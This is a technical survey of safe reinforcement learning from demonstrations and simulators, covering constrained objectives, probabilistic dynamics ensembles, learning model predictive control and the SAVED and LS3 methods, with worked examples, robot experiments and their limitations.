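# Safe reinforcement learning from demonstrations and from uncertainty-aware simulator distributions: approaches and their limits

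## The safety problem and the basic tools

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent is a program that controls a robot, a vehicle or some other process. It acts, observes what happens, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks where some errors injure people or break machines, so the agent cannot experiment freely. One broad strategy is to give the agent knowledge before it starts, from demonstrations, which are recorded runs of the task by a person or an existing controller, or from simulators, where a crash does no physical damage.

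*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated task in which a car must learn to turn right. The agent observes its position, speed and steering angle, and controls speed and steering. At every step it loses reward in proportion to its distance from a goal around the corner, and it earns a bonus of 100 on arrival. Touching the edge of the road counts as a catastrophe. A tight line past the corner can earn a high reward, but it is also the line most likely to touch the edge. How tightly the car can turn safely depends on its width, which varies between cars and which the agent cannot observe.

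### Why an agent cannot learn a danger by meeting it

The obvious remedy is to subtract reward whenever the car touches the kerb, but the agent then learns only after the event, and slowly. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) points out that even an agent with a carefully shaped reward has to violate a constraint many times, because the effect of a crash must propagate back to the earlier decisions that led to it. This is acceptable in a simulator, where fifty crashes only take some computing time, but not on a street, where the penalty is meant to prevent even the first crash.

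In one version of the problem, no algorithm can do better than guess. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls it "Heaven or Hell". An agent faces two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them in advance. Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error, either because the environment occasionally resets or because the agent can reach any state from any other.

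Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, analysed what happens without that assumption. An agent that is certain to approach optimal behaviour eventually in any computable environment must keep trying everything, infinitely often. Unless the environment offers near-maximal reward forever, such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or become unable to reach any state in which it could be destroyed, which the paper counts as incapacitation. The theorem does not apply to a car that has to take one corner, because that requires far less exploration. But a similar dilemma arises in much simpler settings. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studied an agent that chooses in each round between following an existing policy, whose losses can be arbitrarily large, and abstaining, which yields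 zero. For some distributions of inputs, an agent that always acts in the first round has an infinite expected loss relative to the best choice. And if every input lies far from the familiar ones, the agent has no safe way to find out where acting is better than abstaining.

Breaking the deadlock requires information from a source other than the dangerous trial itself. One source is a mentor who answers questions, although Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) showed in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that without further assumptions an algorithm must either query the mentor constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. Another is the assumption that similar situations have similar outcomes, which Liaw and Plaut use to extend trust from a known good case to similar ones. A third is a policy already known to be safe. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional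 Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) assumes one from the start, on the ground that an agent with no information about the system cannot avoid violations while exploring.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives an early and clear statement of the practical problem. It describes exploration as taking actions that look less than ideal now but teach the agent about its environment. Common exploration methods either pick actions at random or treat untried actions as promising, so they make no attempt to avoid dangerous ones. Yet a little prior knowledge is often enough to identify a safer way to learn, such as reading a book about tigers rather than buying a tiger. Engineers usually hard-code this knowledge, for example by making a robot helicopter climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. That works when the designers can list everything that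 might go wrong, which they probably cannot do for an agent running a power grid.

The remedies in that 2016 list include both demonstrations and simulators. Demonstrations could provide a baseline policy, and the agent would explore only within a limited distance of it. In a simulator, the agent could learn about dangers without causing harm, and then act more conservatively in the real world. The list also includes objectives that give extra weight to rare disasters, exploration confined to a region known to be safe, and oversight by a trusted policy or a human. Amodei and colleagues expected some real-world exploration to remain necessary, since no simulator captures a complex situation perfectly.

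### Rewards, costs and budgets

The standard mathematical model of the task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, a distribution of starting states and, in the version used here, a fixed episode length $H$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives, for each state, a probability distribution over actions. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

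$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A constrained Markov decision process adds a safety cost $c(s,a) \ge 0$, separate from the reward, and a budget $d$. With $J_C(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of an episode, the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

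The agent must maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost at or below $d$. The cost can measure many things. For example, the *CRAX* benchmark (2026) assigns a cost for hitting obstacles, exceeding a speed limit, rising too high, touching the ground with the wrong limb or leaving a permitted region.

Folding the cost into the reward requires the designer to guess the right penalty in advance. If each kerb strike loses 5 points and cutting the corner gains 6, the best policy strikes the kerb. With a budget, the designer specifies how much cost is tolerable, and the algorithm can find the penalty. Lagrangian methods subtract $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward, raising $\lambda$ while the policy is over budget and lowering it when the policy is under budget. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) attribute much of this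 formulation's popularity to the compatibility between cost and reward, which lets ordinary reinforcement learning methods handle both.

TRPO, a standard algorithm that maximises reward and ignores cost, exceeded the target cost of 25 per episode in experiments with Ji, Zhou and colleagues' *OmniSafe* (2023), a software library for safe reinforcement learning. It averaged about 56 on a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, and about 202 on a harder course with a simpler robot.

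The rule "keep off the kerb" can be read as a budget on average cost, more strictly as a ban on ever entering the state, or, between the two, as a chance constraint, which limits the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) describes a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, although one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget. Call this policy A, and suppose the cost counts the time steps a car spends on the kerb. Policy B keeps off the kerb in 99 episodes out of 100 and gets stuck on it for 3,000 steps in the other. Its mean cost is 30, which exceeds the budget, but only 1% of its episodes are unsafe, compared with 10% for policy A.

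| Requirement | Formula | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the kerb | $\Pr(\text{any } s_t \text{ unsafe}) = 0$ | fails | fails |
| On the kerb in at most 5% of episodes | $\Pr(\text{any } s_t \text{ unsafe}) \le 0.05$ | fails (10%) | passes (1%) |
| At most 25 kerb steps per episode on average | $\mathbb{E}[\text{unsafe steps}] \le 25$ | passes (10) | fails (30) |

The last two rows are related because the probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. A small enough cost budget therefore enforces a chance constraint, but guaranteeing the 5% limit this way requires cutting the budget from 25 steps per episode to 0.05. Wachi and colleagues note that most work on chance constraints relies on approximations or special assumptions of this sort, because the exact problem is hard. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement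 Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) extended a method for average-cost constraints to cover chance constraints as well, and used it to train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone. They acknowledge that the practical implementation does not meet every assumption of their theory.

A policy that is optimal under a limit on average cost can still vary widely in cost from one episode to the next. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) describes an agent that can go left, which brings one unit of reward and one of damage, or right, which ends the episode. If total damage must never exceed 5, the best policy is to go left five times and then right. If the limit of 5 applies only to expected damage, an optimal policy is to go left with probability 5/6 at each step. A sixth of its episodes involve no damage, and about 13% involve more than twice the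 limit.

According to Wachi and colleagues, algorithms for cumulative-cost constraints usually aim to satisfy them once training has converged, and only encourage safety before then. That may be enough for a car trained only in a simulator, but not for one that keeps learning on the street.

### Planning with a learned model

To avoid a kerb it has never touched, an agent must predict the contact. Model-based reinforcement learning makes this possible by training a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and using it to compare possible plans. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), the template for much of the later work.

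PETS has to deal with two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks with data. For example, someone driving a rental car may not know how wide it is, but can find out in a few careful turns. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself, such as the direction of the next gust of wind, and more data does not reduce it. Cautious experiments can therefore reduce the first kind, but the second requires a permanent safety margin.

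The dynamics model in PETS is an ensemble of five neural networks. Each network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\Sigma$ for the next state, so it can represent the gusts. Training minimises

$$\sum_n \big[\mu(s_n,a_n)-s_{n+1}\big]^\top \Sigma^{-1}(s_n,a_n)\big[\mu(s_n,a_n)-s_{n+1}\big] + \log\det\Sigma(s_n,a_n).$$

The first term reduces the penalty for an error where the network has predicted a large variance, and the second stops the network from predicting a large variance everywhere. Each network trains on its own random sample, drawn with replacement from the recorded transitions. The five networks tend to make similar predictions except where data are scarce, so their disagreement serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

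At each time step, the planner draws a batch of candidate action sequences from a probability distribution, scores each one in the model, shifts the distribution towards the sequences that scored best, and draws again. This is the cross-entropy method. In one comparison by Chua and colleagues, the method clearly beat a single random draw of 2,500 candidates when it used five rounds of 500. To score a sequence, the planner makes 20 simulated copies of the current state, called particles, and moves each one forward by sampling from the networks' predictions. The score is the average total reward across particles. The agent executes only the first action of the best-scoring sequence, observes the state it reaches, and plans again from there, which is called model predictive control. After each trial, the networks train again on the enlarged data.

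Chua and colleagues describe two ways to move the particles. In TS1, each particle draws a new network from the ensemble at every step, while in TS∞ it keeps one network for the whole rollout. Suppose five networks differ only in how far they predict the car will drift sideways at each step, by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 centimetres. After 25 steps, TS∞ spreads the particles up to 50 centimetres to either side, with a standard deviation of about 35. Under TS1 the errors largely cancel, and the standard deviation is about 7. If there is a kerb 40 centimetres to the right, one particle in five crosses it under TS∞ and practically none do under TS1. TS∞ represents the uncertainty more accurately if the real car has a fixed but unknown bias. It also separates the two kinds of uncertainty. The average variance among particles that share a network is aleatoric, and the variance between the networks' average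 predictions is epistemic.

On four simulated tasks, PETS reached the final performance of PPO, a widely used model-free algorithm, in fewer than 100 trials. On the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, PPO needed about 125 times as much data as PETS. Ensembles of probabilistic networks did best on every task except the simplest, and single networks without variance did worst. The choice of particle scheme made little difference. But these experiments measured reward without a safety constraint, and a rare kerb strike affects average reward far less than it affects whether a chance constraint is met.

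The particles offer a direct way to add such a constraint. *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) discards an action sequence if too large a share of its simulated rollouts enters a forbidden state. The resulting risk estimate is coarse. If the true risk is 1%, twenty independent rollouts will show no violation about 82% of the time.

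A deeper weakness is the model itself. Chua and colleagues found that a network's predicted variance can take any value far from the training data, and that it sometimes collapsed to zero or exploded. They fixed this by confining the variance to the range seen in training, which prevents extreme values but doesn't ensure accurate ones. All five networks can also make the same mistake. The planner adds to the problem because it searches for the plan with the best predicted outcome, which favours plans whose predictions are too optimistic. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still lists this among the main hazards of planning with learned models.

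### What demonstrations and simulators supply

PETS collects its first data by running a random controller for one trial, which is harmless in simulation but could cause an accident on a street.

Thananjeyan and colleagues assume access to a modest number of demonstrations that may be slow or clumsy but break no constraint, perhaps from a person steering the robot remotely or from a hand-tuned controller. These runs give the dynamics model its first data. They also show how far each state is from completing the task, which helps when the only feedback is whether the task is done, and they mark out a safe set, the states from which the agent has reason to expect success. Because the runs contain no examples of failure, the user must also provide a test that recognises forbidden states.

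Simulators can produce any number of failures, and varying them can also train a model to represent uncertainty about a new environment. The PETS ensemble represents uncertainty about a single environment. Zhang and colleagues instead draw a new car width for each training episode and never reveal it to the agent, so the ensemble has to represent what is unknown about each new car. Domain randomization also trains across randomly varied simulators, but usually to produce one policy that works in all of them. Zhang and colleagues use the variation to estimate risk, and their agent switches to choosing actions more cautiously in the new environment. The designer chooses the range of variation. In the cornering task, the training widths ran from 0.05 to 0.1, but the widest test car measured 0.2, so the agent had to rely on predictions outside its training range for that car.

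## Planning back to states where demonstrations succeeded

SAVED, the planning method of Thananjeyan and colleagues, uses demonstrations mainly by requiring every plan to end close to a state from which an earlier run finished the task. The plan may pass through unfamiliar states before it gets there. The idea comes from control theory, where proofs support it, but those proofs assume a known model of how the system moves, which SAVED has to learn from data.

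### Learning model predictive control

A planner that looks only a few steps ahead can reach a state from which it can't avoid failure. For example, a racing car that plans one second ahead will accelerate down a straight until the bend comes within that second, and by then it may be going too fast to take the bend. Rosolia and Borrelli (2016), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework*, solved this problem for tasks that a machine repeats from the same start to the same goal. Their controller needs one successful run to begin with, but that run can be very poor. For a racing car, they suggest following the track at very low speed.

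The controller stores every state that a successful run passed through. This collection is the sampled safe set, written $\mathcal{SS}^{j}$ after run $j$. For each state in it, the recording also contains a sequence of actions that led from there to the goal without breaking a constraint. Let $h(s,a)$ be the task cost of one step, for example 1 for every step spent outside the goal (this is separate from the safety cost $c$). Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of permitted states, and let $Q^{j}(s)$ be the lowest recorded cost of finishing from the stored state $s$. At each time step of run $j$, the controller solves

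$$\min_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+N-1}} \; \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} h(s_k,a_k) + Q^{j-1}(s_{t+N})$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad s_{k+1}=f(s_k,a_k),\quad s_k\in\mathcal{X},\quad s_{t+N}\in\mathcal{SS}^{j-1},$$

where $f$ is the known dynamics and $N$ is the planning horizon. Limits on the actions apply too. The controller executes the first action and plans again.

The last condition prevents the trap. Suppose the current plan ends at a stored state $z$. The controller executes the first action, and because the model is exact, the car arrives where the plan predicted. The other $N-1$ actions are therefore still valid. Adding the action recorded after $z$ gives a new $N$-step plan that ends at the next stored state. So if a valid plan exists at one step, one also exists at the next. At the start of a run, the first $N$ steps of an earlier run serve as a valid plan.

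The cost also cannot rise from one run to the next. The controller can always repeat the previous run, so the best plan at the start has a cost no higher than that run's. After each step, the cost of the best remaining plan falls by at least the cost of that step. Rosolia and Borrelli also proved that if the runs settle on a fixed trajectory, that trajectory is optimal over any finite stretch. For non-convex problems, such as driving around an obstacle, they could show only that it is locally optimal.

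In one simulation, a simple car had to travel 54 units, avoid an elliptical obstacle on the way, and stop. The first run, found by brute-force search, took 39 steps. The next four took 21, 18, 17 and 16 steps, and then the controller stopped improving. A separate solver, started from the 16-step route, found no better route nearby.

These guarantees depend on the car arriving exactly where the plan predicted. With disturbances, Rosolia and Borrelli write, "all the guarantees are lost". Later work recovered them for linear systems with bounded disturbances. *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems* (2019) builds a safe set that the controller can stay inside despite the disturbances, and uses linearity to extend it to every weighted average of safe states. In an example from *Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative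 Tasks* (2019), a set of this kind grew over four runs while the cost fell to a steady value. Averaging is not safe in general. If one recorded run passes a tree on the left and another passes it on the right, their average goes through the tree.

The original construction is still in use. *Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC* (2025) relies on it for racing drones.

### What SAVED plans for

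Thananjeyan and colleagues wanted the same behaviour from a robot whose dynamics are nonlinear, noisy and unknown. They kept the shape of the problem and replaced its exact parts with learned ones. In the notation used above, SAVED solves

$$\min_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+N-1}} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} h(s_{t+i},a_{t+i}) + V(s_{t+N})\Big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad s_{t+i+1}\sim \hat f(s_{t+i},a_{t+i}),\quad \min_{z\in\mathcal{SS}}\lVert s_{t+N}-z\rVert\le\alpha,\quad \Pr(s_t,\dots,s_{t+N}\in\mathcal{X})\ge\beta.$$

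The task cost $h$ is 1 outside the goal and 0 inside it, so the user only has to define what counts as finished, which is much easier than designing a reward that guides the robot to the goal. But on a task that takes 70 steps, a planner with a horizon of 15 assigns the same cost of 15 to every plan it considers.

The terminal value $V$ estimates how many steps remain after the plan ends. Training starts with the demonstrations, where a state 40 steps before the end gets a value of 40. It later uses the agent's own runs, so the estimate follows the current policy. Both $V$ and the dynamics model $\hat f$ are ensembles of five networks, as in PETS.

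The second condition replaces the sampled safe set with a region around it. A noisy robot never lands exactly on a recorded state, so SAVED accepts any state within a distance $\alpha$ of a stored one. It discards an action sequence if even one of its simulated rollouts ends outside the region. But the distance is crude in the navigation tasks described below, because it adds differences in position and velocity as if they had the same unit. A state with the same position as a safe one can count as close to it even if the agent is moving noticeably faster.

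The third condition is the chance constraint, with $\beta$ as the required probability that the whole plan stays within permitted states.

### How the safe set grows

The robot starts with the demonstrations as its data. During a run, it replans at every step, as in PETS, and stores what happens. After the run, the dynamics model and the value function train on all the stored data, including data from failures. The run's states join the safe set only if the robot finished in the goal.

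A planner with a horizon of 15 steps might start with a demonstration that wanders to the goal in 60. At step 10, the agent could follow the demonstration to its step-25 state, which leaves 35 steps to go, for a total of 50. If it could instead cut across to the demonstration's step-40 state in the same 15 steps, only 20 would remain, and the agent would prefer this plan because its total is 35. The states in the middle of the shortcut don't need to be near the safe set. If the run succeeds, they join the set, and on the next run a plan may end halfway along the shortcut, which can lead to an even shorter route.

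This is how SAVED outperforms its demonstrations, and why it tends to find routes that resemble them. Each improvement has to return to known states within one planning horizon. SAVED cannot find a much better route that stays away from the demonstrations for longer than that, unless a series of smaller improvements leads there.

The radius $\alpha$ controls the pace of exploration. When Thananjeyan and colleagues set it too low, the agent could barely explore, its model stayed inaccurate near the goal, and it sometimes made no progress. Setting it too high led the agent to enter unsafe regions early in training. The theory doesn't specify how to choose $\alpha$, so they tuned it for each task.

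As its safe set grows, an agent can come to behave very differently from its demonstrator. In *Vehicle Drift Emergence*, Zhao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated car recordings of conservative driving on a slippery circuit, with the sole objective of making progress round the track. Their controller, derived from Rosolia and Borrelli's, adds a lap to the safe set only if the whole lap passes a test. Among other conditions, the car must not go more than 2 centimetres over the edge of the track. The controller also relaxes its limits on sliding and rotation speed after an accepted lap and tightens them after a rejected one. On the eleventh lap, the car began to drift through a corner, although the objective did not reward drifting and none of the initial recordings contained it.

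### How often a risky plan passes

SAVED discards a plan if more than a share $1-\beta$ of its simulated rollouts violates a constraint. Suppose it uses 20 rollouts, as Chua and colleagues did, and $\beta = 0.8$. It then rejects a plan when more than four of the 20 violate. If the model puts the risk of a plan at 30% and the rollouts are independent, the number of violations follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of four or fewer is

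$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{20}{k}\,0.3^{k}\,0.7^{20-k}\approx 0.24.$$

So a plan with one and a half times the permitted risk passes about one time in four. That might be tolerable for a single plan, but the planner tests hundreds and looks for the passing plan with the best objective value. Plans that score well on the objective often take risky shortcuts, and the test can't distinguish a risky plan that passes its 20 rollouts by chance from a safe one. The table shows the chance that a single plan passes and the chance that at least one of 500 plans with the same risk passes, assuming independent tests.

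| Risk according to the model | One plan passes, $\beta=0.8$ | At least one of 500 passes, $\beta=0.8$ | One plan passes, $\beta=1$ | At least one of 500 passes, $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | nearly 100% | 12% | nearly 100% |
| 20% | 63% | nearly 100% | 1.2% | 99.7% |
| 30% | 24% | nearly 100% | 0.08% | 33% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 95% | 0.0001% | 0.05% |

Even $\beta=1$, which appears to require certainty, lets through plans with a risk of 10% or 20% once the search is large enough. The effect is weaker in the real search than in the table, because the cross-entropy method draws similar plans and safe plans compete with the risky ones. Replanning also helps, because the agent executes only one action before it tests a new batch, but it gives a risky route another chance to pass at every step. Simulating the winning plan again with new rollouts would remove most of the advantage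 it gained by luck.

The rollouts are not really independent either, because SAVED uses the TS∞ scheme, in which each particle follows one of the five networks throughout. Suppose four particles follow each network, and one network predicts that a plan will certainly hit an obstacle while the other four predict no collision. Exactly four of the 20 particles then violate the constraint, so with $\beta=0.8$ the plan passes every time. If the network that predicts a collision is right, the robot hits the obstacle every time. Using more particles would not change this, since a fifth of them would still violate the constraint.

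The tolerance applies to each plan rather than to the whole episode, which is usually longer. If each of the three 10-step stretches in a 30-step episode independently carried the full 20% risk, the chance of at least one violation would be 49%. These are also risks according to the model, which may be wrong.

### Simulated tasks

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared SAVED with five other methods that used the same demonstrations. Behaviour cloning imitates the demonstrations. PETSfD is PETS with a dynamics model that starts from the demonstrations, and it plans far enough ahead to reach the goal because it has no value function. PETSfD Dense has the added help of a cost that measures the distance to the goal. The other two methods are model-free. SACfD is soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, started from the demonstrations, and OEFD mixes reinforcement learning with imitation. The planners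 all used the same simulated test for constraints, while the model-free methods received a penalty of 100 for a violation. The comparison also included SAVED without its safe set. Every method ran three times on each task, which is few for methods that vary this much between runs.

In the four navigation tasks, a point mass with drag and random disturbances must reach a small goal region and stay there. The first task is a long trip across open space. In the second, a large obstacle blocks the direct line to the goal. The third has a similar obstacle with a narrow channel through it, and in the fourth an obstacle surrounds the goal except for a small entrance. The demonstrations follow a deliberately bad route for the first half of each run. In two further tasks, which have no safety constraints, a simulated seven-joint arm must reach a point and another robot must pick up a block and move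 it to a target.

| Task | Demonstrations | Their mean cost | Best cost of SACfD in 10,000 runs | Best cost of OEFD in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1, open space | 50 | 73.9 | 23.7 | 23.8 |
| Navigation 2, obstacle | 50 | 67.9 | 21 | 21.7 |
| Navigation 3, obstacle with channel | 50 | 67.9 | 17.3 | 19 |
| Navigation 4, enclosed goal | 100 | 78.3 | 23.7 | 40 |
| Reaching | 20 | 94.6 | 9 | 60 |
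| Pick and place | 100 | 34.4 | 6 | 6 |

SAVED never violated a constraint in the navigation tasks, and within 100 runs it reached costs comparable to those the model-free methods took up to 10,000 runs to reach. In their first 100 runs, SACfD, OEFD and PETSfD never completed a navigation task. They mostly satisfied the constraints, but an agent that stays far from the goal has little opportunity to hit the obstacle in front of it, so constraint satisfaction is only meaningful alongside the success rate.

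PETSfD Dense beat SAVED on the first and third navigation tasks, where it found shorter routes. It uses distance to the goal, which works very well in open space and also leads the agent towards the channel in the third task. SAVED has to work its way to the channel from the demonstrated routes, so Thananjeyan and colleagues had expected that task to be hard for it. In the second task, SAVED learned faster because following distance gets the agent stuck behind the obstacle. Behaviour cloning sometimes had a higher success rate than SAVED, but it never improved on the demonstrations.

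Thananjeyan and colleagues report that SAVED learned faster than all the baselines on the two robot tasks, but that both model-free methods ended up performing better. They also had to automate the gripper in the pick-and-place task, because the planner draws its actions from a distribution with a single peak, which is a poor fit for a choice between opening and closing.

Without the safe set, SAVED could still complete the navigation tasks, but far less often, especially with obstacles. In pick and place, the safe set made training noticeably more stable. It made no difference in the reaching task, probably because the task is easy. The radius there was 15, compared with 3 in the navigation tasks, so the condition may also have excluded very little.

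Other tests on the second navigation task varied the demonstrations and the risk tolerance. Twenty demonstrations were enough for the agent to succeed consistently, and with ten it succeeded sometimes. Even demonstrations with five times the cost of the final controller led to good solutions without any violations, though training was less steady. Lowering $\beta$ caused many more collisions, and with $\beta=0$, which disables the constraint, most runs ended in a collision or another failure.

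### Tying a knot

The main physical experiment used the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a surgical robot. Cables drive its arms, which makes them imprecise, and they are delicate and expensive to repair. One arm had to wrap a thread around the other arm, which then grasped the thread's end and pulled it through. SAVED learned only the wrapping motion. A hand-written program controlled the second arm and the rest of the first arm's movement.

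Thananjeyan and colleagues supplied 100 demonstrations from a hand-coded controller with added noise, which took about 34 steps on average. Each action could move the arm by at most 1 centimetre. The constraint kept the arm within 1 centimetre of the demonstrated path, since a loop that strays too far may not form a knot. They set the tolerance to $\beta=0.8$ because some risk proved useful for exploring such a narrow region.

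Training on the real robot took 50 runs and about an hour. More than 75% of those runs succeeded, and after the first 15 the arm completed the task fairly consistently, with occasional violations. The baselines succeeded in less than 5% of runs. PETSfD rarely left the tube but almost never finished, while SACfD left it almost every time. After training, SAVED tied the knot in all 20 trials, taking 21.9 steps on average and never more than 25. Twenty trials are too few to rule out an occasional failure, but the robot was clearly faster than its demonstrations.

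In a second experiment, the arm had to trace a figure of eight. The path crosses itself in the middle, and SAVED learned to turn off at the crossing and skip half the figure. This shortcut met all of SAVED's criteria, because it reached the end of the path and every state on it lay within the tube. A safe set contains only states, so it cannot enforce the order in which the robot visits them. Thananjeyan and colleagues had to cut the figure into two pieces, train on each one and join them afterwards. More than 80% of the training runs on each piece then succeeded.

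### What the method assumes

SAVED requires a fixed goal and a starting state that varies very little. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) relaxed both restrictions in *ABC-LMPC*. Their controller gradually adds new starting states by leaving the safe set and returning to it. If the goal changes, it reuses the parts of old runs that passed through the new goal. They proved that the expected cost does not rise from run to run, even for nonlinear systems with random disturbances, provided that the controller knows the dynamics and the distribution of the disturbances.

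SAVED also depends on demonstrations that break no constraint and on a user-supplied test for forbidden states. Such a test is easy to write for a tube around a path but hard to write for "do not tear the tissue". Measuring distance to the nearest safe state only works in low dimensions, so SAVED could not use camera images directly. All the tasks had fewer than about 17 state variables. A later extension learns a safe set from images.

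SAVED's main limitation is that it has no theoretical guarantee. Thananjeyan (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets*, acknowledges that the guarantees no longer hold once the dynamics are unknown, and uses experiments to show that some of the behaviour remains. In the version with proofs, the safe set includes every state that the policy might reach under any possible disturbance, and a plan must return to the set under all of them. SAVED checks only a limited number of rollouts from a learned model, and its safe set covers only the states it has visited, plus a margin of $\alpha$.

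More recent methods that learn the dynamics have stricter requirements. In its proofs, *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) requires the plan to satisfy the constraints under every dynamics model that remains plausible. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) draws a finite number of models, looks for one sequence of actions that brings all of them into a slightly shrunken terminal set, and drops any model that new observations contradict. Requiring a plan to be safe under every remaining model would rule out the plan that one network in five expects to end in a collision. It also makes these methods cautious early in training, when many models are plausible and few plans satisfy all of them.

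Thananjeyan and colleagues also note that the cross-entropy search makes it hard to control a robot at high frequency. Zang, Amine and colleagues (2026), in *SIT-LMPC*, add that the search can fail to find valid plans in noisy systems and can settle too early on one kind of plan. Their successor to ABC-LMPC averages many sampled action sequences, giving more weight to those with lower cost. It repeats this for several penalties on constraint violations. Among the penalties whose predicted trajectory stays within the constraints and returns to the safe set, it picks the one with the lowest cost. If none qualifies, it picks the one with the smallest violation. The computations run in parallel on a graphics processor, fast enough to control a small off-road vehicle more than 100 times per second.

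### When the dynamics change

A state belongs to the safe set because some sequence of actions once led from it to the goal. That success depended on the dynamics as well as the state, but SAVED stores only the state.

Suppose a car enters a bend with a radius of 20 metres at 10 metres per second. Zhao and colleagues give the highest speed at which the tyres can hold a bend, under ideal conditions, as $\sqrt{\mu g r}$, where $\mu$ is the friction between tyre and road, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $r$ the radius. With a friction of 0.6, the limit is 10.8 metres per second, so the car gets round and completes the lap, and the planner adds the state to its safe set. If ice then halves the friction, the limit drops to 7.7 metres per second. The same position and speed would now lead to an accident, and braking in the bend would make matters worse at first, because it uses grip that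 the car needs for cornering. A planner with the old safe set would still count a plan that ends in this state as successful.

The ensemble may also fail to detect the ice. Its five networks disagree where data are scarce, but this car has plenty of data about that bend at that speed. Because friction is not an input, the inputs at the icy bend resemble the earlier data, and all five networks can confidently predict that the car will follow the road. New data will correct the predictions, but the first of that data comes from the car sliding off the road. SAVED can remove old states from its safe set, a feature meant for cases where an improved policy can no longer finish the task from them. Removing them in time would require knowing that the road had changed.

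*IteraOptiRacing* (2025) points out that other cars on the track can make the recorded states impossible to reach within the planning horizon. It describes variants that relax the terminal condition so that the controller can still find a plan. The car can then overtake, but without the condition that the original guarantee depends on.

One remedy is to treat the unknown property as part of the state. Rosolia and Borrelli tried this with a car whose maximum acceleration was not given to the controller. They added an estimate of the limit and its error to the state, and rewarded the controller for reducing the error. The initial estimate was a quarter of the true value. After seven runs, the controller had identified the limit and matched the 16-step route of a controller that was given the limit from the start. Storing such an estimate with each state would distinguish a bend that was safe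 at a friction of 0.6 from the same bend at 0.3. However, the controller in this experiment had the correct equations except for one unknown number, which stayed the same across runs.

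## Learning what is dangerous from images, failures and expert behaviour

A successful demonstration shows where a robot can go, but not how close it came to danger. If a driver keeps a metre away from the kerb, half a metre may be just as safe, or a metre may be the minimum safe distance. SAVED relies on the user to supply a test for forbidden states, but such a test is hard to write for camera images and detects an accident only once it has happened. Experts sometimes cannot state the rule they follow. Researchers have tried to learn what is dangerous from images, recorded failures and the detours that experts take.

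### A safe set for camera images

SAVED's distance to the nearest stored state doesn't work for images. Two pictures of the same scene in different light can differ in almost every pixel, while a block sliding to the edge of the table changes only a few. Finding the nearest state also gets slower as more states are stored. *LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) replaces the distance with a neural network classifier that estimates the probability that a state belongs to the safe set.

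LS3 compresses each 64-by-64 colour image into 32 numbers, called the latent state. The compression network learns by reconstructing images from their latent states. All the other parts work on latent states: an ensemble that predicts the next one, a value function, and classifiers for the goal, the safe set and the forbidden states. LS3 needs the forbidden-state classifier because the planner works with predicted states, which have no real images to which the user's test could be applied. The user has to supply examples of violations to train this classifier.

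The obvious labels for the safe set are 1 for every state on a successful run and 0 for every other state. But failed runs usually begin in the same places as successful ones, so these labels make perfectly good starting states look unsafe. LS3 therefore trains its classifier $f$ towards the label

$$y_t=\max\big(\mathbb{1}[s_t\text{ lies on a successful run}],\;\gamma_S\, f(s_{t+1})\big).$$

A state on a failed run now gets a high label if the next state looks safe. Each round of training can spread high labels one step earlier in the run.

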